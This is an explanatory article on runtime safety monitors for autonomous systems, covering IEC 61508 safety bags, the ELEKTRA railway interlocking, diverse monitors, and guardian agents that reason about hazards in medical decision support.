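# Safety bags and guardian agents: runtime monitors for autonomous agents in open environments

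## Autonomous agents, hazards and the idea of a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor observes a machine or a program while it works and can act to keep it from causing harm. Engineers attach such monitors to systems whose behaviour they cannot fully check beforehand. A safety bag is a monitor that runs on an independent computer and checks only for safety. A guardian agent is a monitor that is itself an agent and reasons about the hazards in another agent's plans or actions. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) lists both terms, along with "safety manager" and "emergency layer", among several names for a component that is separate from the control software and acts as the last barrier when everything else fails.

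Most systems that need such a barrier are autonomous. *Safeguarding autonomous systems* (Müller, Jung and colleagues), a review covering vehicles, industrial robots and medical devices, uses the term "autonomous system" for a technical system that reaches its objectives without outside intervention, even when conditions are uncertain. Often no operator is ready to take over, so the barrier has to work automatically to stop a bad action in time.

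### A robot that carries loads among people

A wheeled robot carries boxes through a warehouse where people also walk. The core system, the part that does the task, is navigation software that reads a laser scanner, plans a route to the right shelf and drives the motors. A second component, the monitor, reads the distance to the nearest obstacle and the speed of the wheels, and can apply the brakes. It has no map or list of deliveries.

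ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. When designing a monitor, it helps to treat a hazard more concretely, as a state or event that can lead to harm, because a monitor can react only to something it can detect. The robot rolling quickly towards a person a short distance away is a hazard, and so is a tall load that leans as the robot turns. The monitor has to detect such hazards and respond before they cause harm.

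An intervention is an action the monitor takes on the core system, such as braking, refusing a command or taking over the steering. Its goal is a safe state, one that the robot can reach and stay in without harm. For a warehouse robot this is usually a standstill, but not always. Masson cites research on accidents between people and robots in which most injuries came from the robot crushing a person against an object. A robot that stops at that moment keeps the person pinned. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, accordingly calls for designers to define the safe conditions for each application.

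### Safe is not the same as correct

A robot that halts in an empty aisle for no reason is safe, but it is not doing its job. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard reference for the field's vocabulary, distinguishes correct service from safety. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, while safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment.

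An agent can have either property, safety or correctness, without the other. A robot that takes a box to the wrong shelf, but moves slowly and keeps well away from people, is safe but incorrect. If it delivers the right box on time but passes dangerously close to a worker, it has completed its task unsafely. The monitor's rules cover the danger to the worker, not the choice of shelf.

A monitor could easily keep a robot from running into people by forbidding all movement. Masson remarks that such a monitor may be safe but is of no interest. *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a summary of work on robots in shared spaces at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, therefore also requires that a mobile robot always be able to reach states in which it is moving. Avižienis and colleagues had already listed safety and availability (readiness for correct service) among the attributes that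 conflict and force designers to make trade-offs.

A monitor can get this trade-off wrong in two ways. A miss is an unsafe action that the monitor lets through, and a false alarm is a safe action that it blocks. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, put numbers on both. Their subject is monitors for machine-learned perception, such as the detection of pedestrians, but the arithmetic carries over to the warehouse. Each situation gets one score for safety and another for progress on the mission, both summed over what happens afterwards. From these scores they define three averages:

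- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the safety score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score of a core system that makes no errors minus the score of the real, monitored one.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the mission score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored core system. Suppose the warehouse robot's software issues 1,000 drive commands, 40 of them unsafe. The monitor blocks 36 of the unsafe commands and misses four. It also blocks 50 of the 960 safe ones. If every miss counts as one point of lost safety and every false alarm as one point of lost progress, then the averages per command are a safety gain of 0.036, a residual hazard of 0.004 and an availability cost of 0.050. A monitor that blocked every command would raise the safety gain only to 0.040, but would raise the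 availability cost to 0.960.

Real errors vary in severity. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian, which is less dangerous when the pedestrian is on the sidewalk than on the road. False alarms can also cause harm, as when a robot brakes sharply with someone close behind it. Safety gain can therefore be negative, meaning that a bad enough monitor makes the system more dangerous than it was without one.

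### Four means to dependability, and where a monitor fits

Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the cause of an error, which is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. In the warehouse, a smear on the scanner's window is a fault, an obstacle map with a person missing from it is an error, and the robot driving at that person is a failure. Many errors never lead to a failure; in this case, the person may walk away first.

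Engineers have four means of dealing with this chain. Fault prevention keeps faults from entering the system, for instance through standard components and automatically generated code. Fault removal finds and corrects existing faults by testing in a simulator or by proof. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they would lead to. One common forecasting technique is HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), in which, as Masson explains, analysts attach guide words such as "more" or "late" to each element of the system. Attaching "late" to "brake", for example, identifies late braking as a possible hazard. Fault tolerance assumes that some faults will survive all these efforts and tries to keep them from causing failures.

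The monitor is a form of fault tolerance, which Avižienis and colleagues divide into error detection and system recovery. It does both when it detects that the robot is too close and moving too fast, and then stops it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) also classifies safety monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms that add a safeguard beyond verification before use.

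The fit is imperfect because braking does not get the box to the shelf. Under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, a robot that stops mid-delivery has still failed, and they call this a halt failure. The monitor has replaced a failure that could have been catastrophic with a minor one. They call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A monitor of this kind tolerates faults to preserve safety, giving up the service if necessary.

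None of the four means makes the others unnecessary. Avižienis and colleagues argue that each is a human activity and therefore imperfect, and that designers also have to apply fault removal and fault forecasting to the fault-tolerance mechanisms themselves. A monitor has faults of its own, so someone has to test it or prove properties of it.

### Open environments and formal verification

An environment is open when nobody can list or model all its possible situations in advance. A fenced-off robot cell in a factory is close to the opposite, but a shopping centre is open. Masson recounts that in July 2016 a Knightscope security robot patrolling one in Silicon Valley failed to detect a toddler who had fallen to the ground and drove into the child, causing a minor injury. Müller and colleagues give the unpredictability of such places as one reason industry still used few autonomous systems.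 They also found that several design methods, including one for an autonomous ferry, assume a fixed number of accidents or scenarios. Developers can write down the conditions under which a system should work, such as types of road, ranges of speed and weather, which they call its operational design domain. But Dario and colleagues point out that developers often turn to machine learning precisely because they cannot specify the domain well. A monitor does not escape the problem entirely, because somebody has to recognise a hazard before writing a rule against it. ISO/IEC's definition of "safe" likewise covers only protection from recognised hazards.

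Formal verification proves mathematically, before a system operates, that a model of it has a stated property. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes two methods. Deductive verification derives the property logically from a description of the system, while model checking uses a tool to examine all the model's possible behaviours automatically. A successful proof covers every run of the model, whereas testing covers only the runs that somebody tried. The paper's example is a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites, with a small safety program that stops the robot when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The researchers used a variant of model checking that works directly on the program to prove that its decisions obey this rule. The proof does not cover perception errors, late messages or uncertain actuators, so the system can still fail in an open environment even if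 the proof is flawless.

### Monitors that report and monitors that act

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) adopts an earlier survey's distinction between runtime verification, which detects violations after the fact, and runtime enforcement, which blocks, edits or replays unsafe actions. In the warehouse, a monitor that only reports lets the safety engineer find out on Monday that the robot passed too close to three people on Friday, while an enforcing monitor would have applied the brakes at the time.

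A passive monitor, which only reports, cannot stop the robot by mistake and can be easier to install. Masson describes one on an autonomous research vehicle that only read the traffic on the vehicle's communication buses. Its builders therefore did not have to change the vehicle's own code, which can upset the software's timing and invalidate an earlier certification.

ROSMonitoring places monitors between the parts of a robot's software on ROS 2, a widely used platform for robot programs. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, extended it to long-running operations such as driving to a destination. In logging mode, the monitor records events for later analysis. In filtering mode, it holds each message until it has a verdict, then decides whether to pass the message on.

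An active monitor must be able to change the robot's behaviour as well as observe it, and blocking messages is not enough to do this. If a monitor blocks the navigation software's progress reports after the software has accepted a destination, the robot keeps driving and the rest of the system is left uninformed. To stop the drive, Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor has to send a cancellation for that particular destination.

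### Observe, judge, intervene

All active monitors run some version of the same loop. The warehouse robot's monitor reads the distance and speed, compares them with a rule, brakes if the rule requires it, and then takes the next reading. Masson notes that most rules are if-then conditions, such as "if the platform goes too fast, then brake."

Paltrinieri and Ferrando apply the loop to a simulated robot with a wheeled base and an arm. Their rules allow the base to drive only when the arm is in a safe position, and forbid new arm movements or opening the gripper during a drive. If a program sends a request to drive the base while the arm is stretched out, the monitor intercepts the request, turns it into an event that names the operation, and sends the event to a separate component, the oracle, which holds the rules and returns a verdict. Here the verdict is a violation, so the request never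 reaches the navigation software. The monitor replies to the program with a refusal in the proper format, because the program would otherwise wait indefinitely for an answer. When the verdict is favourable, the monitor forwards the request and also submits the navigation software's answer to the oracle. If that second check fails after the software has accepted the drive, the monitor cancels the drive.

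In the simulation, permitted requests went through as usual and conflicting ones did not, without any change to the navigation or arm software. The monitor slows the system because it waits for the oracle at every step. For a fixed workload, the added delay grew roughly in proportion to the number of operations.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that take their plans from a language model. It checks one set of conditions before each action and another afterwards, against the updated state of the scene. On any violation, it halts the robot and rejects every later action so that the planner cannot override the stop. LAAS-CNRS prefers temporary interventions, which the monitor switches on and off as the state of the system changes. Under the first design, if the warehouse robot stopped for a person, it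 would stay in the aisle until someone restarted it. Under the second, it could move again once the person had walked past.

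## The safety bag, an independent computer that checks only for safety

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical and electronic systems that people rely on for safety, defines a safety bag as "an external monitor, implemented on an independent computer to a different specification". It limits the monitor's role to ensuring safe actions. The warehouse robot's monitor would count as a safety bag if it ran on its own computer and its builders worked from a different specification than the navigation team. The definition is in clause C.3.4 of Part 7, the standard's catalogue of techniques. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) reprints the catalogue's first edition, from 2000.

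Under the clause, the safety bag is meant to protect against faults in the specification and the implementation that remain after reviews and tests. Specification faults are harder to find, because a program that correctly implements a wrong specification will pass every test that engineers derive from that specification.

### What each part of the definition contributes

"External" means outside the program being monitored. A check inside the navigation software does not run if that software crashes or takes a wrong branch that skips the check.

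The independent computer guards against hardware faults. *SafeDSE* (2026), a method for comparing safety architectures, catalogues arrangements in which a "checker" (the monitor) watches a "doer" (the core system). A checker on the doer's own processor can detect an implausible output, and a checker on a separate processor can still do so after a random hardware fault in the doer's processor. A separate processor does not help with systematic faults, which are design or coding mistakes shared by every copy of a program. For those, the catalogue relies on diversity, which means implementing the checker differently from the doer so that it does not repeat the doer's mistake.

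Giving the safety bag a different specification also protects against errors in the navigation software's specification. Suppose that specification sets the top speed near people at 2 metres per second because somebody misread a table, and the correct figure is 1. Two teams that program from it will both produce robots that go too fast, even if they work independently. A team that starts from a hazard analysis has a fair chance of arriving at 1, unless it relies on the same misreading of the table.

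Under the clause, the safety bag continuously monitors the main computer to keep the system out of unsafe states. If it detects the main computer entering a potentially hazardous state, either the safety bag or the main computer has to bring the system back to a safe one. If the main computer does this, the system doesn't need a second path to the brakes, but recovery depends on the component that has just gone wrong.

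Finally, engineers have to qualify the safety bag's hardware and software to the appropriate safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508 has four levels, of which SIL 4 requires the most rigorous development. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) applies the standard's 2010 edition to a machine-learned component with a monitor. Developers must first establish sufficient independence between the two by analysing and removing the causes of failures that could affect both or spread from one to the other. They may then treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, and the monitor takes over the component's original SIL.

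This transfer is much of the technique's appeal, because the most rigorous work goes into a comparatively small program and developers can keep changing the large one. But it also means that if the monitor's rules omit a hazard, no qualified component protects against it.

### ELEKTRA, a railway interlocking with a safety bag

The catalogue's only reference for the technique is a conference paper from October 1986, *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*. Engineers in Austria were applying the same idea to railway signals at the time.

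An interlocking is the signalling equipment at a station or junction that prevents conflicting train movements. According to Bellini, Nesi and Zaza, it basically shows a stop signal unless the route is clear and safe. Railway News' *Railway Interlocking Systems Explained* gives three conditions for a clear signal. The points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another, must be locked in the right position, the track ahead must be proven clear, and no conflicting route may be set. Engineers write out the details for each site in a control table, because track layouts vary by station and rules vary by country.

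Alcatel Austria began developing ELEKTRA, an electronic railway interlocking, in 1985. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes its two forms of redundancy. For safety, ELEKTRA has two channels of different design. For availability, it uses active triplicated redundancy, in which three copies run at once and a failed copy can recover while the system stays in operation.

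Neither form could replace the other. Three copies of one program protect against a broken processor, but all three will repeat any mistake in the program. Two different channels can expose the mistake, but when they disagree there is no majority to show which one is right, so the interlocking has to hold the trains.

The main channel does the interlocking work of handling requests, moving points and setting signals. For checking, *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) specified a separate safety module to guarantee the system's safety. The module was called a safety bag by 1991, when Klein published an article on ELEKTRA's "safety-bag expert system".

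Nejdl and colleagues wrote the module's checks as production rules in OPS83, a programming language for artificial intelligence. A production rule pairs a condition with an action. The program that runs the rules, called a production system, stores facts, finds the rules whose conditions match them, and carries out those rules' actions. In an interlocking, the facts would be like "section 4 is occupied" or "points 12 are locked to the left". A rule might be "if the main channel requests to clear a signal, and any section on that signal's route is occupied, refuse". The prototype they were building had about 100 to 200 such safety assertions.

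Rules of this form suit a second channel. They look nothing like an ordinary step-by-step control program, so the people who write them are less likely to repeat its mistakes. A railway inspector can also check each rule against the regulation it comes from. The IEC catalogue's entry on artificial intelligence similarly says that engineers might derive the rules for a diverse channel directly from the specification and check them against it.

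That entry concerns a riskier use, in which the software corrects faults as well as detecting them. A draft of the standard's software part (IEC, 1997) recommended safety bags at SIL 2 to 4 but advised against fault correction by artificial intelligence at the same levels. These positions are consistent on a railway, because a mistaken correction could send a train into an occupied track, while a mistaken refusal delays it.

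### One route request through both channels

Suppose a signaller requests a route from an entry signal to platform 2, over points 12 and track sections 4 and 5. In a two-channel interlocking of this kind, the request could proceed as follows:

1. The main channel looks up the route in its control table. It needs points 12 to the left and both sections free.
2. It confirms that no conflicting route is set, moves the points, waits for a detector to report their new position, and locks them.
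3. It proposes a command to clear the entry signal.
4. The safety bag takes this command, together with the reported state of the points, sections and signals, and runs its rules. It does not search for a route or work out which points to move.
5. If none of the refusing rules matches, the signal clears. If one does, the signal stays at stop.

Suppose a fault makes the main channel release the lock on points 12 too early, while its records still show them as locked. The main channel then proposes the clear signal. The safety bag's rules refuse a clear signal without a report of locked points, so the train waits. The IEC catalogue gives the same policy for diverse programs in any system with a safe state. Unless all the programs agree, the output must lead to the safe state.

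The safety bag misses other faults. If the main channel mistakenly sets a route to platform 3 while the points are locked and the track is empty, the route meets every safety rule, and the train goes to the wrong platform safely. A faulty track detector is more serious. If it reports section 5 as free while a wagon stands there, and both channels rely on that report, the signal clears. Using different software in the two channels does not prevent this common-cause failure.

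### ELEKTRA's record in service

Kantz and Koza reported that the first ELEKTRA system went into operation in 1989. By 1995 about 15 were running and more were being installed. The design was therefore practical enough for a railway to buy repeatedly, but this record is too short to establish a very low failure rate.

Fifteen systems over six years amount to at most 90 years of operation, and the actual total is lower because the systems started at different times. If a system has a probability *p* of failing in any one year, the probability of *n* years without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 0.05 for *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300. The IEC catalogue therefore gives 300 years of operation as the experience needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 100 per year. Ninety years without a failure would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below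 about one in 30 per year, so the case for an interlocking's safety has to rest mainly on its design.

### Assertions, N-version programming and recovery blocks

The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint describes several other techniques for catching software faults during operation. They differ from a safety bag and from one another mainly in what they compare.

| Technique | Comparison | Response to a mismatch | What can escape |
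|---|---|---|---|
| Failure assertions | The program's data against conditions written into the same program, before and after a sequence of statements | The program reports an error | Faults for which nobody wrote a condition |
| N-version programming (diverse programming) | The outputs of N programs, all written to one specification, against each other | A vote, or a move to the safe state | Errors in the shared specification |
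| Recovery block | The result of one program section against an acceptance test | The program undoes the section's side effects and runs an alternative | Wrong results that pass the test |
| Safety bag | The main computer's actions against separately specified safety conditions | A return to a safe state | Safe but incorrect actions, and hazards missing from the conditions |

If three versions of the warehouse robot's navigation software calculate speeds of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.9 metres per second for the same situation near a person, a majority vote discards the 1.9. But if their shared specification wrongly allows 2 metres per second, all three may calculate 1.9, and the vote will accept it. A safety bag with a limit of 1 metre per second would block that command. If the versions instead disagree about which shelf to go to, choosing 14, 14 and 41, the vote discards the wrong shelf, 41. A safety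 bag would allow it because no shelf is dangerous.

N-version programming can also be used in systems that have no safe state. For these, the catalogue suggests taking a majority vote, using the middle value, or freezing the outputs until the versions agree again. A safety bag needs a safe state to return to, but its builders have to write only the safety conditions, whereas N-version programming requires several complete versions of the program.

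Of the three alternatives, the recovery block is closest to a safety bag, because it also tests a result against a condition instead of comparing it with a second result. But the recovery block aims to complete the task, so the program tries alternative sections until one passes the test. This works well for a calculation, where the program can restore the old values and start again. The program cannot undo a robot's movement after the robot has driven into somebody, so for a robot the test has to come before the action.

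Assertions take the least effort of these techniques, and a program can contain many of them. But they run on the same computer as the code they check, and often the same programmer writes both, so one misunderstanding may affect both.

The 1997 draft did not rank the safety bag above its competitors:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure assertions | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
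| Safety bag | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Diverse programming | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Recovery block | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

Under the draft, a developer who left out a highly recommended technique had to give a reason and get the assessor's agreement. But these four belonged to a group of eight alternatives, and developers needed to use only one, so a SIL 4 project could do without a safety bag.

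### The diverse monitor, on the same computer or a separate one

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) replaced the 2000 catalogue after a technical revision. Practitioners using the second edition call the safety bag a "diverse monitor" and no longer always require a second computer.

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for people who assess software against the standard, includes diverse monitors that run on the same computer as the function they watch, as long as they are independent of it. It lists them as valuable at every SIL, particularly SIL 3 and 4. Any such monitor must cover the minimum safety requirements.

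The guide also rates a diverse monitor R2 on the standard's informal scale of rigour, which runs from R1 to R3. R2 is for methods with objective acceptance criteria that can give high confidence, while R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The general advice for the scale is to use R2 where available for SIL 3 and the highest rigour available for SIL 4. A diverse monitor therefore meets the advice for SIL 3, but it is less certain whether it does for SIL 4, especially since the guide covers that level only in part.

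*Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, from Risknowlogy, a company that trains safety engineers, presents running the monitor on the same computer as the system it checks as an option for SIL 2 to 4 when a second computer is impractical. It describes a monitor on a separate computer as physically more independent.

Its worked example is a pump that doses a chemical. The controller calculates a flow but cannot run the pump until the monitor opens a gate, which it does for one cycle at a time. Before opening the gate, the monitor makes four checks:

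- The message from the controller is intact and new.
- The requested flow is no higher than 100.
- The request has not risen by more than 10 within 10 milliseconds.
- If the request is above zero, the measured flow is above zero too.

A request for 75 that comes 10 milliseconds after one for 60 is below the ceiling, but the increase of 15 makes the monitor switch the pump off. The last check is meant to detect a pump that does not respond, but in Risknowlogy's sample code it also prevents the pump from ever starting. The measured flow is zero at rest, so the monitor rejects the first positive request and the flow stays at zero. The check needs an exception for the first moments after a start, and each exception makes the monitor a little harder to verify.

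The example also includes a watchdog, a timer that puts the output in its safe state unless it is reset regularly, which only the monitor may do. If the shared processor hangs, both programs stop, the timer runs out and the hardware switches off the pump. Even a monitor on the same computer therefore depends on a small piece of independent hardware. A processor that keeps running but calculates wrongly is harder to guard against, because the error can affect both the controller and the monitor.

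### Safety bags for spacecraft and test vehicles

A spacecraft is often out of contact with its operators, so it needs on-board protection if its software makes decisions. *Software Safety Supervision On-board Autonomous Spacecraft* surveys standards, techniques and earlier autonomy projects, and describes two generic components that its researchers built and experimented with. The first is an on-board safety bag that monitors a set of safety properties. The second is a "plausibility checker" on the ground that helps operators validate procedures (sequences of commands that the on-board software interprets) before uploading them.

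The plausibility checker and the on-board monitor have different information. Suppose a procedure tells a telescope to turn by 400 degrees. The plausibility checker can flag this without time pressure, because the number is always wrong. A turn of 40 degrees may be harmless from one starting position but sweep the telescope across the sun from another. Only a monitor on board has access to the telescope's position at that moment, but it has to respond immediately. The safe state is also harder to define than on a railway, because a spacecraft in orbit cannot stop.

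Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005) describe a software agent that had been running on NASA's EO-1 spacecraft since 2003. The agent recognises events of scientific interest, points the spacecraft at them and selects the most valuable data to send to Earth. Its designers tried to prevent anomalies, and to detect and respond automatically to any that still occurred, using redundant safeguards in a layered architecture. If one safeguard misses a mistake, another may catch it, but an assessor has to work out what all the safeguards do in combination. This is easier with a safety bag, which gathers the safety conditions in one place where an assessor can read them together.

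*Validation of Safety Necessities for a Safety-Bag Component in Experimental Autonomous Vehicles* (Brini, Crubille and colleagues, 2018) proposed a safety bag for the test vehicles of the Heudiasyc laboratory in France. The safety bag compares the vehicle's current state with safety rules and then takes or disables actions. The team's risk analyses indicated significant danger during experiments and a significant reduction in that danger with the safety bag. The reduction is an analyst's estimate that depends on how completely the team identified the hazards.

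ELEKTRA's safety bag also depends on people to identify hazards in advance. John Fox and Subrata Das addressed this limitation with the guardian agent, which reasons about hazards itself.

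## The guardian agent, a monitor that reasons about hazards

In July 2000 John Fox and Subrata Das published *Safe and Sound*, a book about using artificial intelligence where a small error can become a catastrophe. Fox, a cognitive scientist, had been developing decision-support software for doctors since the 1980s with a team at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London (Wyatt, 2022, *Recollections of John Fox*). Because the software was for the care of real patients, the team wanted design tools that could guarantee some degree of quality (Fox, 2001, *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*).

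Good design tools do not remove every danger. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, point out that a program can work exactly as its designers intended and still give bad advice, for instance when a patient has an unusual combination of illnesses. Fox and his colleagues therefore added active safety management, in which a well-built system also looks for hazards while it operates and deals with the ones it finds. A guardian agent does this for other agents. (Developers now also use the name for monitors built on language models.)

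Fox and Thomson describe two "Guardian" functions for medical software. One monitors how people use the program and flags unusual or possibly harmful events. The other intervenes when a decision or action looks inappropriate, or when nobody has acted on a clinical hazard. ELEKTRA's safety bag only checks proposed commands, so it cannot respond when nobody acts. In a hospital, inaction may be the danger, as when a patient's white cell count collapses and no one orders antibiotics.

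Not every program needs such functions. Fox and Thomson propose starting each project with a short HAZOP study and assigning the program to one of four risk levels. A program that might recommend a drug the patient must not take belongs to the highest level, and one that cannot affect illness or death belongs to the lowest. For the three higher levels, they propose a separate safety process alongside ordinary quality control, which can include active safety management.

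### Why medicine needed more than a list of prohibitions

A railway's safety bag can refuse any doubtful command because a waiting train is safe, but a cancer patient is not safe while waiting for treatment. Hammond, Harris and colleagues explain in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* that a dose that works well against the tumour is usually close to one that threatens the patient's life. They therefore count anything that weakens a necessary treatment or makes it more toxic as a possible source of hazards.

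Stopping a treatment halfway can be dangerous too. Huang, Jennings and Fox's *An Agent Architecture for Distributed Medical Care* describes medical agents built to distinguish cancelled tasks, which had not yet begun, from abandoned ones, which had. Cancelled tasks normally need no follow-up, but abandoned ones usually need corrective action, for example when a patient has to come off a drug after taking it for some time. A monitor that stops such a treatment therefore needs a way to determine what should happen next.

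Medicine also has too many combinations to write a rule for each. 500 drugs can form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three, even without accounting for the patient's age and other illnesses. Fox and Khan, in *From decision support systems to autonomous agents*, identify patients with several conditions and prescriptions as a growing problem, because the doctor who prescribes one drug may not know how it interacts with the others.

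Probabilities could in principle replace the missing rules. A program would estimate how likely each outcome was, multiply that by how good or bad the outcome would be, and choose the treatment with the best expected result. But Fox, Glasspool and colleagues observe in *Towards a canonical framework for designing agents to support healthcare organisations* (2006) that detailed statistics rarely exist for every combination of patient characteristics, and may be impossible to obtain for a new treatment. Even then, doctors often have reasons for or against an action. Huang and colleagues' agents worked with such reasons, labelling each by its effect on an option, such as "support", "weaken" or "exclude", without attaching a number.

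### Hammond's safety principles

Fixed rules can still cover many situations if they are general enough. Hammond and colleagues looked for such rules while preparing OaSiS, a program to help doctors follow any cancer protocol. These protocols are the detailed plans that doctors follow when they test cancer treatments, and a clinic might use as many as 40 of them, each 30 to 50 pages long. The researchers analysed "many written protocols" (they give no number) and talked to clinical and pharmacy staff.

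They set out four principles in detail. The examples date from 1994:

| Principle | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the patient from a side effect | A necessary treatment has a hazardous effect, and a compatible action helps to avoid it | Give fluids before chemotherapy that causes vomiting, to avoid dehydration |
| Warn about mistakes in carrying out a treatment | Doing a necessary action incorrectly has a hazardous effect | Infuse the drug piroxantrone slowly, because it can cause seizures |
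| Do not make a hazard worse | An action aggravates a hazardous effect of a necessary treatment, and a harmless alternative exists | Avoid gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, during and just after treatment with cisplatin, which can damage them too |
| Do not weaken a necessary treatment | An action makes the treatment less effective, and is either unnecessary or replaceable | Avoid aspirin with interferon-alpha 2a, and use indomethacin instead |

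OaSiS was meant to apply the last two principles to changes that doctors made to its recommendations. If a doctor added gentamicin to a plan that contained cisplatin, the program would flag the addition and look for a safer alternative. This is close to a guardian agent, except that the program monitors a doctor.

A general principle is useful because it covers cases nobody has listed. Suppose a knowledge base contains 10 cancer drugs that harm the kidneys and 20 other drugs that aggravate kidney damage, each with a harmless alternative. The third principle covers all 200 pairs, including those that no doctor at the hospital has prescribed.

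The guardian agent does not cover hazards that nobody knows about. Hammond and colleagues mention that doctors always give the cancer drug taxol before cisplatin, because the reverse order can cause a severe shortage of white blood cells. A program could not work this out from a list of each drug's separate effects, so somebody had to discover the interaction in patients and enter it into the program.

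The researchers first wrote the principles as if-then rules that the record of treatment decisions had to satisfy after every change. These rules could not express the order of events, or the difference between what a doctor may do and must do. The researchers therefore experimented with a modal logic, which adds operators to ordinary logic. In their notation, [SAFE]a means that action *a* is safe, [AUTH]a that somebody has authorised it, and [OBLG]a that it is obligatory. An action can be safe without being authorised, and a program that uses these operators can distinguish the two.

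Hammond and colleagues had not yet decided how to represent instructions that rule out particular reasons for changing a treatment. One protocol, for example, forbids doctors to use a high blood level of bilirubin, a waste product, as a reason to reduce the dose of the drug etoposide, though reducing it for another reason may be acceptable. Such an instruction is hard to write as a rule about actions, but easier if the program can treat the reason itself as something to accept or reject.

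### Safety reasoning in the domino model and PROforma

Fox and Das's agent works with reasons of this kind. Its design is the domino model, so called because its diagram looks like a domino. Fox and colleagues describe six kinds of information (beliefs, goals, candidate solutions, decisions, plans and actions) and seven processes that connect them. For a chemotherapy patient whose latest blood test shows few white cells, they might work as follows:

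1. The agent derives a goal from its beliefs. Few white cells mean a high risk of infection, so the goal is to prevent one.
2. It proposes candidate solutions, such as giving antibiotics or postponing the next round of chemotherapy.
3. It assembles arguments for and against each candidate. Postponement gives the white cells time to recover, but the tumour may grow in the meantime.
4. If the question is what to believe, such as whether the patient already has an infection, it adopts the best-supported answer as a new belief.
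5. If the question is what to do, it commits to a plan.
6. It breaks the plan down into actions, such as prescribing a particular antibiotic and ordering another blood test.
7. The results of these actions become new beliefs, and the cycle can start again.

The agent reasons about safety at several points in this cycle. In the first step, a sign of danger can create a goal even if nobody has asked the agent a question. In the third step, a hazard becomes an argument against a candidate. In the last step, new test results can show that a plan has become dangerous since the agent adopted it. A safety bag, by comparison, usually checks at one point, between a decision and its execution.

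Developers write such an agent's decisions, plans and actions in a language called PROforma. Because PROforma is based on logic, software tools can check a program for some kinds of gaps and contradictions before anyone uses it. Fox and Khan report that the breast cancer team at the Royal Free Hospital in London had used a PROforma system for about four years. The system recommended treatments with supporting reasons, and the doctors made the final decisions.

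According to Fox and Khan, little more than the "flick of a switch" would let the same software carry out its decisions without supervision. In Huang and colleagues' earlier system, a recommendation to refer a patient went no further until the user endorsed it, so the user was the safety check. If a hospital removes this step to save time and money, something else has to look for the hazards the doctor would have noticed.

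### A treatment plan that two agents argue over

In *A Guardian Agent Approach to Safety in Medical Multi-agent Systems*, Modgil and Fox give the job of reasoning about safety to a separate agent, the Guardian. It builds arguments about safety and exchanges arguments with other agents so that together they arrive at safe activities. The work was part of ASPIC, a project that developed theories of argumentation and built software components based on them.

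Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Argumentation for Decision Support*, work through a medical case that shows how such an exchange can go. Their own program, called Drama, gathers all the arguments in one agent, and they present the drug facts only as an illustration. With the roles divided between a treating agent and a Guardian, the case of a patient at risk from blood clots could run like this:

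1. The treating agent proposes aspirin, because it makes platelets, the blood cells that form clots, less likely to stick together. The proposal assumes that nothing about this patient rules out aspirin.
2. The Guardian tests the assumption. One of its rules links drugs that increase stomach acid to ulcers in patients who have had gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and take nothing to reduce the acid. The patient's record shows past gastritis and no acid-reducing drug.
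3. The Guardian objects that aspirin could give this patient an ulcer, and sends its reasons along with the objection.
4. The treating agent looks for a reply. It could dispute the record or choose another drug. Instead it adds a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, so that the Guardian's objection no longer applies.
5. The Guardian checks the revised plan, including the new drug. If it finds no further hazard, the patient receives aspirin together with the inhibitor.

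A safety bag with the same rule about ulcers would have refused the aspirin in step 3. The treating agent would then have had to find another plan without knowing what was wrong with the first.

Atkinson and colleagues make objections of this kind systematic by giving every argument for an action the same five parts. In certain circumstances, an action will have an effect, which achieves a goal, which promotes a value. For aspirin, the effect is less sticky platelets, the goal is to prevent clots, and the value is efficacy. Drama then works through five questions:

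- Is there another way to get the same effect?
- Is there another way to reach the same goal?
- Are the assumptions true?
- Does the action have a side effect that harms some other value?
- Will the action have the promised effect?

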